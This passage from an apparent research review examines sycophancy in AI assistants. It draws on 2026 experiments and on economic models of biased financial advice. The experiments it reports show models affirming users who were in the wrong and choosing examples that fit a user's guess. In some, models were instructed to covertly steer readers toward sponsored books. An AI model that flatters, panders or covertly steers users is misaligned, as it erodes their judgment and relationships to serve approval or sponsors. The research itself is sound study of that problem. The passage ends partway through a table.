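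Warning people about sycophancy has had limited success. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label at all. The labels changed what people thought of the assistant but not how far its advice swayed them. By the study's preset criterion, a label counted as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

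### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested what happens when people don't correct for evidence having been selected to suit them. To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 users are each 70% sure of a claim, and 70 of them tell a chatbot that it is true while 30 say that it is false. If the chatbot gives each user examples that fit what they said, 70 will end up certain that the claim is true and 30 certain that it is false. The average belief is still 70%, so the users have become certain without learning anything as a group.

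In the experiment, 557 people attempted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence in the guess. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12 but would have to revise the guess after seeing 2-8-14.

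| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically but gave it no instructions for choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have mattered more than praise. This fits the vaccine model, where the chatbot misleads the user without complimenting her.

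The ordinary chatbot's responses may not reflect sycophancy, because a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, as Batista and Griffiths note. Participants also couldn't propose their own sequences, whereas a real user can ask for a counterexample. Some of the apparent benefit of random sequences may come from who finished the task, since 16% of the group that saw them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences.

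### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

The puzzle chatbot supplied only number sequences, while an assistant that gives advice usually mentions some opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the combined effect on 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, how much money to give a stranger, and how to estimate a tax bill.

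Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Both assistants ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, but the sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The default opening message included the user's leaning, so the assistant usually had the kind of information that memory might otherwise supply.

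The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic assistant, whose arguments were 77% supportive, narrowed it by only 0.03, which could be chance. Sycophancy removed most or all of the advice's moderating effect, but it didn't drive people further apart than they were without a chat.

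Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further in the direction they were leaning. Only six predicted both that the assistant would make people's choices more similar and that sycophancy would counteract that effect.

One conversation in the paper suggests an explanation. A participant was leaning toward taking on many small counting jobs for pay. The assistant agreed that this could raise the participant's earnings, but added that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. Someone leaning toward more work has probably already thought of the money, so the warning may influence them more than the encouragement does. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that mild flattery makes people more open to advice, and that users may have learned to "decode" it, which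 would mean they discount it.

The study's evidence that users discount an AI's agreement is mixed. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than other people did. Experience may have taught them to discount agreement, or they may be better at getting useful information. But people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI moved no further than anyone else.

People with different tastes should often choose differently, so a smaller gap between their choices isn't necessarily an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, however, the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more certain of their choices. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty further but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically clear. A user's confidence after a chat is therefore not a reliable sign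 that the advice helped.

### Advice about a quarrel

People are usually more attached to their side of a quarrel than to a first thought about a tax estimate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of cases taken from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts where members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

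The paper then reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live assistant for eight turns. Those with the affirming assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read an affirming reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

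One experiment also tested whether people discount advice they believe comes from an AI. Some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the adviser less and rated its advice lower, but the advice influenced them just as much, as in the study of warning labels, where people also lowered their opinion of the adviser without correcting for its advice. Participants in the experiment often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser more objective were more affected by its agreement.

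### Why the two results differ

Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that affirms with one that disapproves. The second comparison can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had wanted a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

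Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant, and a second step removed validating language from its replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people considered conflicts with other people. After a single conversation, the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. So some of the effect in *Science* probably came from the critical assistant. The two studies measured different outcomes, though, since blaming someone else isn't the same as being unwilling to apologise.

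Sycophancy may also have been stronger in the study of quarrels than in the study of 30 decisions. Both teams matched their main assistant to commercial products, but they measured different things. The ordinary assistant in the decision study devoted more than a third of its arguments to the other side, while the affirming assistant in the quarrel study seldom raised the other person's point of view. The same commercial model might well list the risks of an investment but leave out a partner's side of an argument.

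The kind of decision also differed. Participants had first seen most of the 30 tasks only minutes earlier, so their leanings were probably weak, and the economic models predict the most pandering when clients are confident. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral tasks and the rest, but a moral task such as sharing three dollars with a stranger hardly threatens anyone's self-image. They accept that agreement may do more harm when a person's identity or ego is at stake.

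Finally, Cheng and colleagues mostly measured what people intended to do, while many of the 30 decisions involved real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, combined a moral question with a real payment. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The model affirmed people's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people trusted the model considerably more. Donations averaged £26 after talking to the model, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with the model lowering donations by as much as £10.

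The donation study is also rare in comparing a model's advice with the answer it gave when no user was involved. Asked directly how to divide the prize, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, it averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the people it was advising. The result shows how far a model's advice can move from the answer it gives alone, though this isn't clearly pandering, since how much to give away is largely the donor's choice.

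These differences explain much, but not all, of the apparent conflict between the two studies. None of these experiments compares people who discussed their own quarrel with an ordinary assistant to people who discussed it with nobody. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an ordinary assistant makes people slightly more willing to apologise, as the 30 decisions would suggest, or less willing.

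### Whether users want more agreement

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether users want more agreeable advice. In the *Science* experiments, people rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the affirming adviser. In the 30 decisions, people found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A few of these choices determined which chatbot a participant got later.

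Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared several levels of sycophancy in one experiment, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no added instructions. Even without instructions, the model sided with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three standard tests, where a model that ignored those views would score about 50%. Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't clearly prefer either sycophantic version to the ordinary one.

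| Study | Versions compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming or disapproving | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging | Affirming (54.6% chose it out of the three) |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or accuracy-first | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic or ordinary | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

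The results fit together if users dislike an assistant that is less agreeable than today's models but gain little from a more agreeable one. In that case, a developer might lose some goodwill by making its assistant more candid but would gain none by adding flattery. Investors in the Boston video experiment likewise gave lower ratings to human advisers' advice when it contradicted them.

It is less clear what users dislike about the candid versions. The accuracy-first instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two effects. If tone is the problem, a more tactful assistant could disagree just as often without losing approval. In the choice among three assistants, people who picked the affirming one mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave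 the most useful advice.

Current products are consistent with this picture. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering version. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy. The comparison covers only first replies, with no other information about the user, so it can't show whether sycophancy has grown in products that remember their users.

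Participants also chose sensibly when to consult the assistant, doing so more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. But unlike the people on Reddit who wanted affirmation, they had no personal problems to discuss.

### Three weeks of conversations

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one that lasted three weeks. In it, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. The conversations were about something unwise the user had done or was considering in their personal life, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so unwarranted agreement could do harm.

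By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but listed it as exploratory, so that result needs repeating. They suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those around them than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

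People felt better understood by the assistant as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory between conversations. An assistant with memory might strengthen that feeling, but the study did not test one. None of these experiments establishes how months of conversation with an assistant that remembers its users would affect their judgment or relationships.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. A user who has used an assistant for a year has had more chances to learn how readily it agrees, as the informed user in the vaccine simulation gradually does. But the simulated user learns by noticing that the replies match whatever she has just said. A user whose opinion is already in the assistant's memory can ask a neutral question, get an answer that agrees with her, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

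## Who pays for the advice, and what competition does

Users like today's assistants better than more candid ones, but that preference matters to a developer only if it affects revenue. Whether it does depends on who pays for the advice, and for what. Economists have studied this question most closely in financial advice. A client may pay a flat fee, a yearly percentage of her savings, or apparently nothing, because the adviser collects a commission from the company whose product she buys.

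### What a commission does to advice

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, describe an adviser who helps a client choose between two products, A and B, each of which suits some clients better than the other. After learning about her circumstances, he estimates the probability that A is the better match. He earns a commission on whatever she buys, but an unsuitable sale also costs him something, such as a complaint, a fine or a bad conscience. If w is that cost, he recommends A whenever its probability of being the better match is above

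½ − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2w.

If products A and B pay the adviser equal commissions, he recommends whichever he thinks is more likely to suit the client, and his advice is unbiased. Suppose instead that A pays him $400 more than B, and an unsuitable sale costs him $1,000. He then recommends A whenever he thinks it has at least a 30% chance of being the better match. If his estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, he recommends A to 70% of clients instead of 50%, and the share who get the right product falls from 75% to 71%. All of the harm falls on the 20% of clients for whom he thinks B is somewhat better.

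Like the adviser in the fund example, this one pushes a product but doesn't pander. But it matters whether the client recognizes his bias. A wary client works out that a recommendation of A is right only 65% of the time. A naive client assumes he has no bias, so she thinks it is right 75% of the time and will pay too much for A. Naive clients seem to be common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, in which more than half thought advisers gave completely independent advice.

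### Why advice often looks free

*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) uses a similar model to explain why so few advisers charge clients directly. Suppose B is a plain product that pays no commission, and the adviser also charges a fee for his time. A naive client expects him to recommend A half the time. If he cuts his fee by $50 and the seller raises the price of A by $100, she thinks she is no worse off. But he recommends A 70% of the time, so she pays an extra $70 on average to save $50, and the adviser and the seller share the $20 difference. They can keep doing this until the fee reaches zero. The higher price also lets the seller pay a larger commission, which makes the advice worse.

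Wary clients wouldn't be fooled by this, but some commission can improve the advice they get. Suppose A suits only 30% of clients. An adviser who earned the same either way could recommend B to everyone without asking any questions and be right 70% of the time. A $400 commission on A would make him indifferent between the two products before he asks anything, which gives him the most reason to investigate. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that the best commission for wary clients is above zero but below that level. Prendergast's manager faced a similar choice between effort and honesty.

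A flat fee therefore removes the adviser's reason to push A, but it also removes one reason to find out which clients need it. In the model, banning commissions makes wary clients less likely to end up with the right product, but it helps naive clients, at least if their advisers care little about suitability.

In this model, commissions are more profitable when the firm knows how much a client trusts advice. It doesn't need to know what she thinks of the products. If the firm has to make everyone the same offer and enough clients are wary, it can't exploit the naive ones without losing the wary ones. If it can offer a choice, naive clients pick free advice with an expensive product, and wary clients pay for advice and get a cheaper product. A firm that could already tell them apart could make each client a different offer. An assistant's memory might reveal this kind of trust, as in the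 ChatGPT entry about a user who relied on its advice.

### When competition makes sellers honest

*Conflicts of Interest, Information Provision and Competition in Banking* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2004; final version 2007) gives the most hopeful account of competition. In its model, two banks sell different products, such as a pension and life insurance, and clients don't know which they need. A bank can find out by investing in advice, but it then has to decide whether to send some of its clients to the other bank.

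Suppose 60% of clients need a pension and the rest need insurance. The right product is worth $100 to a client and the wrong one $40. Each lie that leads to a sale costs a bank $10 in reputation, and investing in advice costs it $1 per client in the market. If the bank that sells pensions has no competitor, it tells every client that a pension suits them and charges $76, the pension's average value. Lying to a client who needs insurance brings in $76 and costs the bank $10.

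If the insurance bank enters the market and clients learn nothing more, they will value the pension $12 more than insurance on average, so the pension bank can charge $12 and take every client. The insurance bank can avoid this by giving honest advice. If it charges no more than $10, it gains nothing by lying, so clients can believe it. In equilibrium, it charges $10 and the pension bank charges $22. All clients ask the insurance bank first and buy what it recommends. It sends 60% of them to the pension bank but earns an average of $4 per client before the cost of advice, instead of nothing. Clients gain about $83 on average, compared with nothing under the pension monopoly.

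Competition keeps advice honest here by pushing the price of a product below the cost of lying to sell it. That requires lying to cost something. In this example, neither bank would invest in advice if a lie cost less than $2.50, because an honest bank would have to keep its price too low to recover the investment. Clients also have to know the prices and be able to infer each bank's motives from them.

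A single bank that sold both products would also be honest, because it could charge the same for each and would gain nothing by misdirecting clients. But without competition it would charge $100 for either, and clients would be no better off than under the pension monopoly.

### When trusted managers pander

Clients in that model are uninformed but don't hold mistaken opinions. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) studies investors who do. These investors are too anxious to buy risky assets alone, so they hire a manager they trust. Their trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising rather than past performance. Each investor trusts one of two managers more and would feel more anxious making the same investment with the other, so the manager she trusts more can charge her a fee without losing her.

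That fee is a fixed share of the extra return she expects, over and above what a bank account pays:

fee = θ/(1 + θ) × (expected extra return)/2.

θ measures how much investors' trust in the two managers differs. When θ is 0, everyone trusts both equally and competition drives fees to zero. When θ is 1, its highest value, the fee is a quarter of the expected extra return.

Suppose investors expect technology shares to earn 8% more than a bank account and a dull fund of equal risk to earn 4% more, but the shares actually earn 4% more and the fund 8% more. If θ is 1, managers charge 2% a year for the shares and 1% for the fund. Investors also put twice as much money into the shares, so managers earn four times as much from the shares as from the fund. After fees, investors earn 2% more than a bank account on the shares and 7% more on the fund. If a manager persuaded an investor that the shares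 would earn only 4% more than a bank account, and her other opinions stayed the same, he would earn a quarter as much from her shares.

This is pandering to beliefs, and it can happen without a third party paying a commission. The managers know the true returns, but they earn most from the investments their clients are most enthusiastic about. Gennaioli and colleagues point to the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when even managers who specialised in cheap, unfashionable shares began buying technology stocks. They don't conclude that investors should avoid such managers, because in this example even the technology shares beat the bank account, where the most anxious investors would otherwise have left their money.

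A manager who avoids fashionable shares should earn better returns, and new investors may credit him with skill. Gennaioli and colleagues add this possibility in a longer version of the model and prove that the two managers never both pander if investors trust them equally. Fees are then zero, so a manager loses nothing now by going against his clients' opinions and may gain a reputation. If investors never leave the manager they trust, however, he has to give up fees today for a reputation that takes time to build. With the returns above, the paper's formula implies that both managers then pander if the variance in returns due to luck is more than twice the variance due to skill, even if they value future profits as much as present ones. Gennaioli and colleagues could not fully solve the cases in between.

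| Model | What clients get wrong | What competition does |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues | Nothing, though they don't know which product they need | Makes advice honest if lying costs sellers enough |
| Inderst and Ottaviani, naive clients | The adviser's motives | Lowers prices and commissions, which reduces the bias |
| Gennaioli and colleagues, equal trust | The returns on investments | Stops at least one manager from pandering |
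| Gennaioli and colleagues, clients who never leave | The returns on investments | Little, so both managers may pander |

Competition pushes advisers to offer what clients think is valuable. That helps when clients can recognise good advice, or at least the motives behind it. But a naive client will think an adviser who openly charges a fee is more expensive than one who seems free, so honest advisers can't easily win her business. There is little field evidence on competition. In the Indian insurance audit, mentioning a rival agent improved the advice in only one of four situations.

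If these models apply to AI assistants, the number of competing assistants matters less than how easily users can judge them and leave. An assistant's memory of a user probably makes leaving harder, since a new assistant starts with no knowledge of her. She may also trust an assistant that knows her over an equally good one that doesn't, which would raise θ. Both points are inferences from a model of human money managers.

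### What happened when the rules changed

Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice from the end of 2012, so advisers had to charge clients directly. The ban covered the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of unaffected British clients for comparison. The United States offers better comparisons because its states differ on whether brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and because in 2015 the federal government proposed extending that duty to brokers who advised on retirement accounts.

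A fiduciary duty raises the adviser's cost of making an unsuitable sale, which is w in Inderst and Ottaviani's formula. If it doubled that cost from $1,000 to $2,000, the adviser in the example would recommend A only when A had at least a 40% chance of being the better match, instead of 30%.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities, which combine an investment fund with insurance, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, from $32 billion to $26 billion, while sales of the high-expense ones fell by 52%. A general loss of interest in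 annuities would probably have affected cheap and expensive products more evenly. The government issued the final fiduciary rule only in April 2016, so the industry had changed what it sold before it had to comply. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares annuity sales in neighbouring places under different state laws. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Do fiduciary rules work or do they backfire*, it uses 2013–2015 sales records from one of the five largest annuity companies, for counties that face each other across state borders. People on either side of a border should be fairly similar, so differences in what advisers sold them are more likely to come from the law.

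Bhattacharya and colleagues found that fiduciary duty raised fixed costs but also made low-quality advice more expensive to give, contrary to the common objection that it only adds paperwork and drives advisers out of business. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the advice.

Yuan (2025), in *From Conflict to Trust*, used the federal fiduciary rule to study broker misconduct. Some states already imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers, so the rule changed less there. After 2016, misconduct fell by 20% to 40% more in counties where the duty was new than in the comparison counties.

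These studies are good evidence that advisers respond to incentives, but they measured what brokers sold and how often brokers broke the rules, not whether brokers contradicted clients. An adviser who earns no commission can still lose a client by disagreeing with her, so removing commissions could reduce product pushing without reducing pandering.

### How assistants earn money

Developers of AI assistants sell subscriptions, but many users pay nothing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) argue that the high cost of running the models makes advertising and paid placement attractive. They write that by April 2026 major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in assistants, although advertising in chat had earlier been described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". AI developers and online retailers were also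 building ways to shop through assistants. The paper cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers used generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

| How the adviser earns | What this rewards | What he gains by knowing the client |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for one piece of advice | Doing little work | Little, unless she might come back |
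| Commission from the seller | Pushing the product that pays most | He can tell whether she takes advice at face value |
| Percentage of her savings | Agreeing with her hopes | He can tell which investments excite her |
| Subscription | Getting her to renew, by being useful or agreeable | A rival who doesn't know her is less attractive |
| Advertising | Prolonging use and promoting sponsors | He can match advertisements to her interests |
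| Cut of her purchases | Getting her to buy, and to spend more | He can predict what she will accept |

The first three rows draw on the models and evidence about financial advisers. The last three, which matter most for AI assistants, are mostly inference.

A subscription at a fixed monthly price rewards the developer for renewals, not for long conversations in themselves, since each conversation costs money to run. In *Financial Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani show that the right to cancel a contract early can improve advice, because clients who bought something unsuitable cancel and the seller bears the cost. A monthly subscription gives users a similar right, but it encourages good advice only where users can recognize poor advice.

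It is also unclear whether flattery brings in subscribers. In the experiments that compared ordinary assistants with more sycophantic ones, users didn't clearly prefer the extra flattery. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for developers by three former US government officials, asks whether companies have tested how sycophancy affects how many users stay and how many switch to paid accounts. It also asks whether longer memory increases use or subscription revenue. Developers could answer both questions by comparing randomly chosen groups of their own users.

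A developer that earns money each time a user sees an advertisement gains from longer conversations. An assistant might prolong a conversation by agreeing with the user or by giving less complete answers. A developer that earns money only when the user buys something has less reason to prolong the conversation and more reason to persuade the user to buy.

A cut of purchases works much like a commission. If every shop paid the same percentage, the assistant would have little reason to favour one shop over another, much like the bank that sold both products. But it would still earn more from an expensive product than a cheap one, and nothing from telling the user that she doesn't need either.

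### Chatbots with instructions to sell

Salvi and colleagues tested how well a chatbot could steer people toward sponsored products. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to each choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

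| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

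The chat format made little difference by itself. When the chat just listed sponsored books first, readers chose them slightly more often than on the search page, and the difference could be due to chance. The rate more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. All five models followed the instruction, with no clear differences among them. Labels and a warning lowered the rate by less than six percentage points, which could also be due to chance. This is another case in which telling people about an influence hardly weakened it.

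Only 22% of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually identified the right books. Readers seemed content with their choices. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

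The harm to these readers was small because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. But real sponsors might pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on their merits. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show that current models will push products effectively when told to, but not that any company has told its assistant to.

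Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models in a set-up that favoured a sponsored option. Ten open models recommended it 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53% of the time. When the user asked for a comparison of the options, the averages fell to 1% and zero, respectively. For GPT-4o, this worked better than changing the background instructions, which lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. However, the user has to suspect a problem or be in the habit of asking for comparisons. Newer models with better sales instructions might also slant the comparison itself.

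Neither project tested whether a stored profile makes this steering more effective. The book experiment could test this by giving the chatbot either the reader's own profile or a stranger's. If readers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot had their own profile, the developer could earn more from sponsors by remembering its users. A further test could check whether the chatbot sells more by using what it knows about a reader's needs or by praising her opinions.

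### Human advisers who expect the client to ask an AI

AI assistants also compete with human advisers, whose clients can ask ChatGPT or Claude for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model how an adviser might respond. The adviser wants to move the client's decision toward a target, which could be the right answer or one that serves his own interests. He can predict what her AI will say, but he doesn't know whether she will ask it. She averages her own opinion with the advice she gets, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more.

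Suppose the client with the employer's shares plans to sell 20% of them, and the adviser wants her to sell 60%. She gives his advice twice the weight of her own opinion. If she never consulted an AI, he would tell her to sell 80%, and she would sell 60%. Now suppose there is an even chance that she will also ask an AI, which would recommend selling 40%. She would give its answer as much weight as her own opinion and his advice combined. His best recommendation is then 86%, which leads her to sell 64% if she doesn't ask the AI and 52% if she does. He can't get her to sell 60% in both cases, because he has to choose one number before he knows whether she will ask the AI.

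This adviser exaggerates away from her opinion, which is the opposite of pandering, and exaggerates further to offset the AI. If the AI pandered and told her to sell only 20%, he would say 92%. A sycophantic assistant could therefore make a well-meaning human adviser's statements less accurate too, but not his view of what she should do.

Liu and Sinchaisri also consider a client who thinks her AI has information about her that the adviser lacks, as she might if it had a memory. With the same starting numbers, if she believes that half of her uncertainty about the decision concerns her personal circumstances, the weight she gives the AI's answer rises from 50% to 69%. The increase comes from her belief about the AI, whether or not its memory has improved the answer.

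These results depend on two strong assumptions: that the adviser doesn't care whether she likes his advice, and that she takes his number at face value. If she knew he exaggerated, she would discount what he said, as the client in the fund example did.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, who made an initial estimate, saw advice and then gave a final estimate. When participants saw advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI and from a personal AI, they used both but kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. Adjusting the organisation's advice to offset errors in the personal AI's advice made the final estimates more accurate on average, though errors remained. These results support the model's account of how clients combine advice. However, the researchers wrote all of the advice beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether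 human advisers have started to exaggerate in this way.

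## Changing what advisers and clients know about each other

A regulator or developer who can't change how an adviser earns money can still change what the adviser and client know about each other. Telling the client about a commission should help if she pays too much because she doesn't know the adviser earns one. Hiding her opinion from him should help if he agrees with her to please her, but it can't help if he is sincerely mistaken or pushes one product on everybody.

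### Disclosing the adviser's interests

The client in the fund example allowed correctly for her adviser's commission. In their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether real people can do this. They paid students to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jars closely and sent them advice. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and the rest earned more if it was high. Only some estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

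Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 a jar on average when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about it discounted the advice, but not by enough. They earned less than estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that the advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and also felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators knew about the conflict.

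Later experiments gave mixed results on whether disclosure does harm. The same three researchers found a similar effect with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Ismayilov and Potters found no clear effect in either direction in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow his advice, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when people could decide in private, so it may matter less to someone typing to software.

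In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, disclosing who was biased reduced false recommendations somewhat, but the Indian insurance agents switched to recommending products that the disclosure rule didn't cover. On this evidence, disclosure is a weak remedy even for commissions, where the client at least knows which way the advice is biased.

### When users notice the personalization

The equivalent disclosure for an AI assistant would tell the user that stored information about her had affected the answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether noticing such influence protects people. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, using real market data with the names removed. Participants then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The assistant argued for one of the six possible rankings,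 assigned without regard to the participant's own ranking. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. This personalization did not change the evidence or the recommendation.

Of the participants who heard these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved further toward the assistant's ranking. They noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.4 in the other group, and said the assistant had influenced them more. But they didn't rate its advice as more correct or the assistant as more trustworthy. Matching the assistant's tone to participants' personalities had no clear effect on their rankings.

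The researchers asked about tailoring after the second ranking, so some people may not have noticed it until they were asked. No money was at stake, and personalization didn't clearly change how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The assistant wasn't pandering, since it kept to its assigned ranking even when the participant disagreed. It made the same case more persuasive by using facts about people's circumstances, the kind of information good advice requires. An assistant that remembers only its user's needs could still use them to steer that person.

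Unlike the client in the fund example, a user who learns that her profile affected an answer can't correct for the effect, because she doesn't know what the answer would have been without the profile. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing her an unpersonalized version alongside the personalized one so that she can compare the two.

### One request under five remedies

The other approach is to keep the user's opinion from the model. In the roof example, a surveyor who couldn't tell what the owner thought had no reason to pander. Suppose the client with the employer's shares writes, "I believe my employer's shares are a safe place for my savings." Her assistant has three notes about her: she retires in three years, holds most of her savings in those shares, and regards them as safe.

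| Remedy | What the model works from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, tailor afterwards | Her message alone, then its own draft and all three notes | The stored opinion comes back at the second step |
| Pass on needs but not opinions | Her message and the notes on retirement and savings | Her message still contains the opinion |
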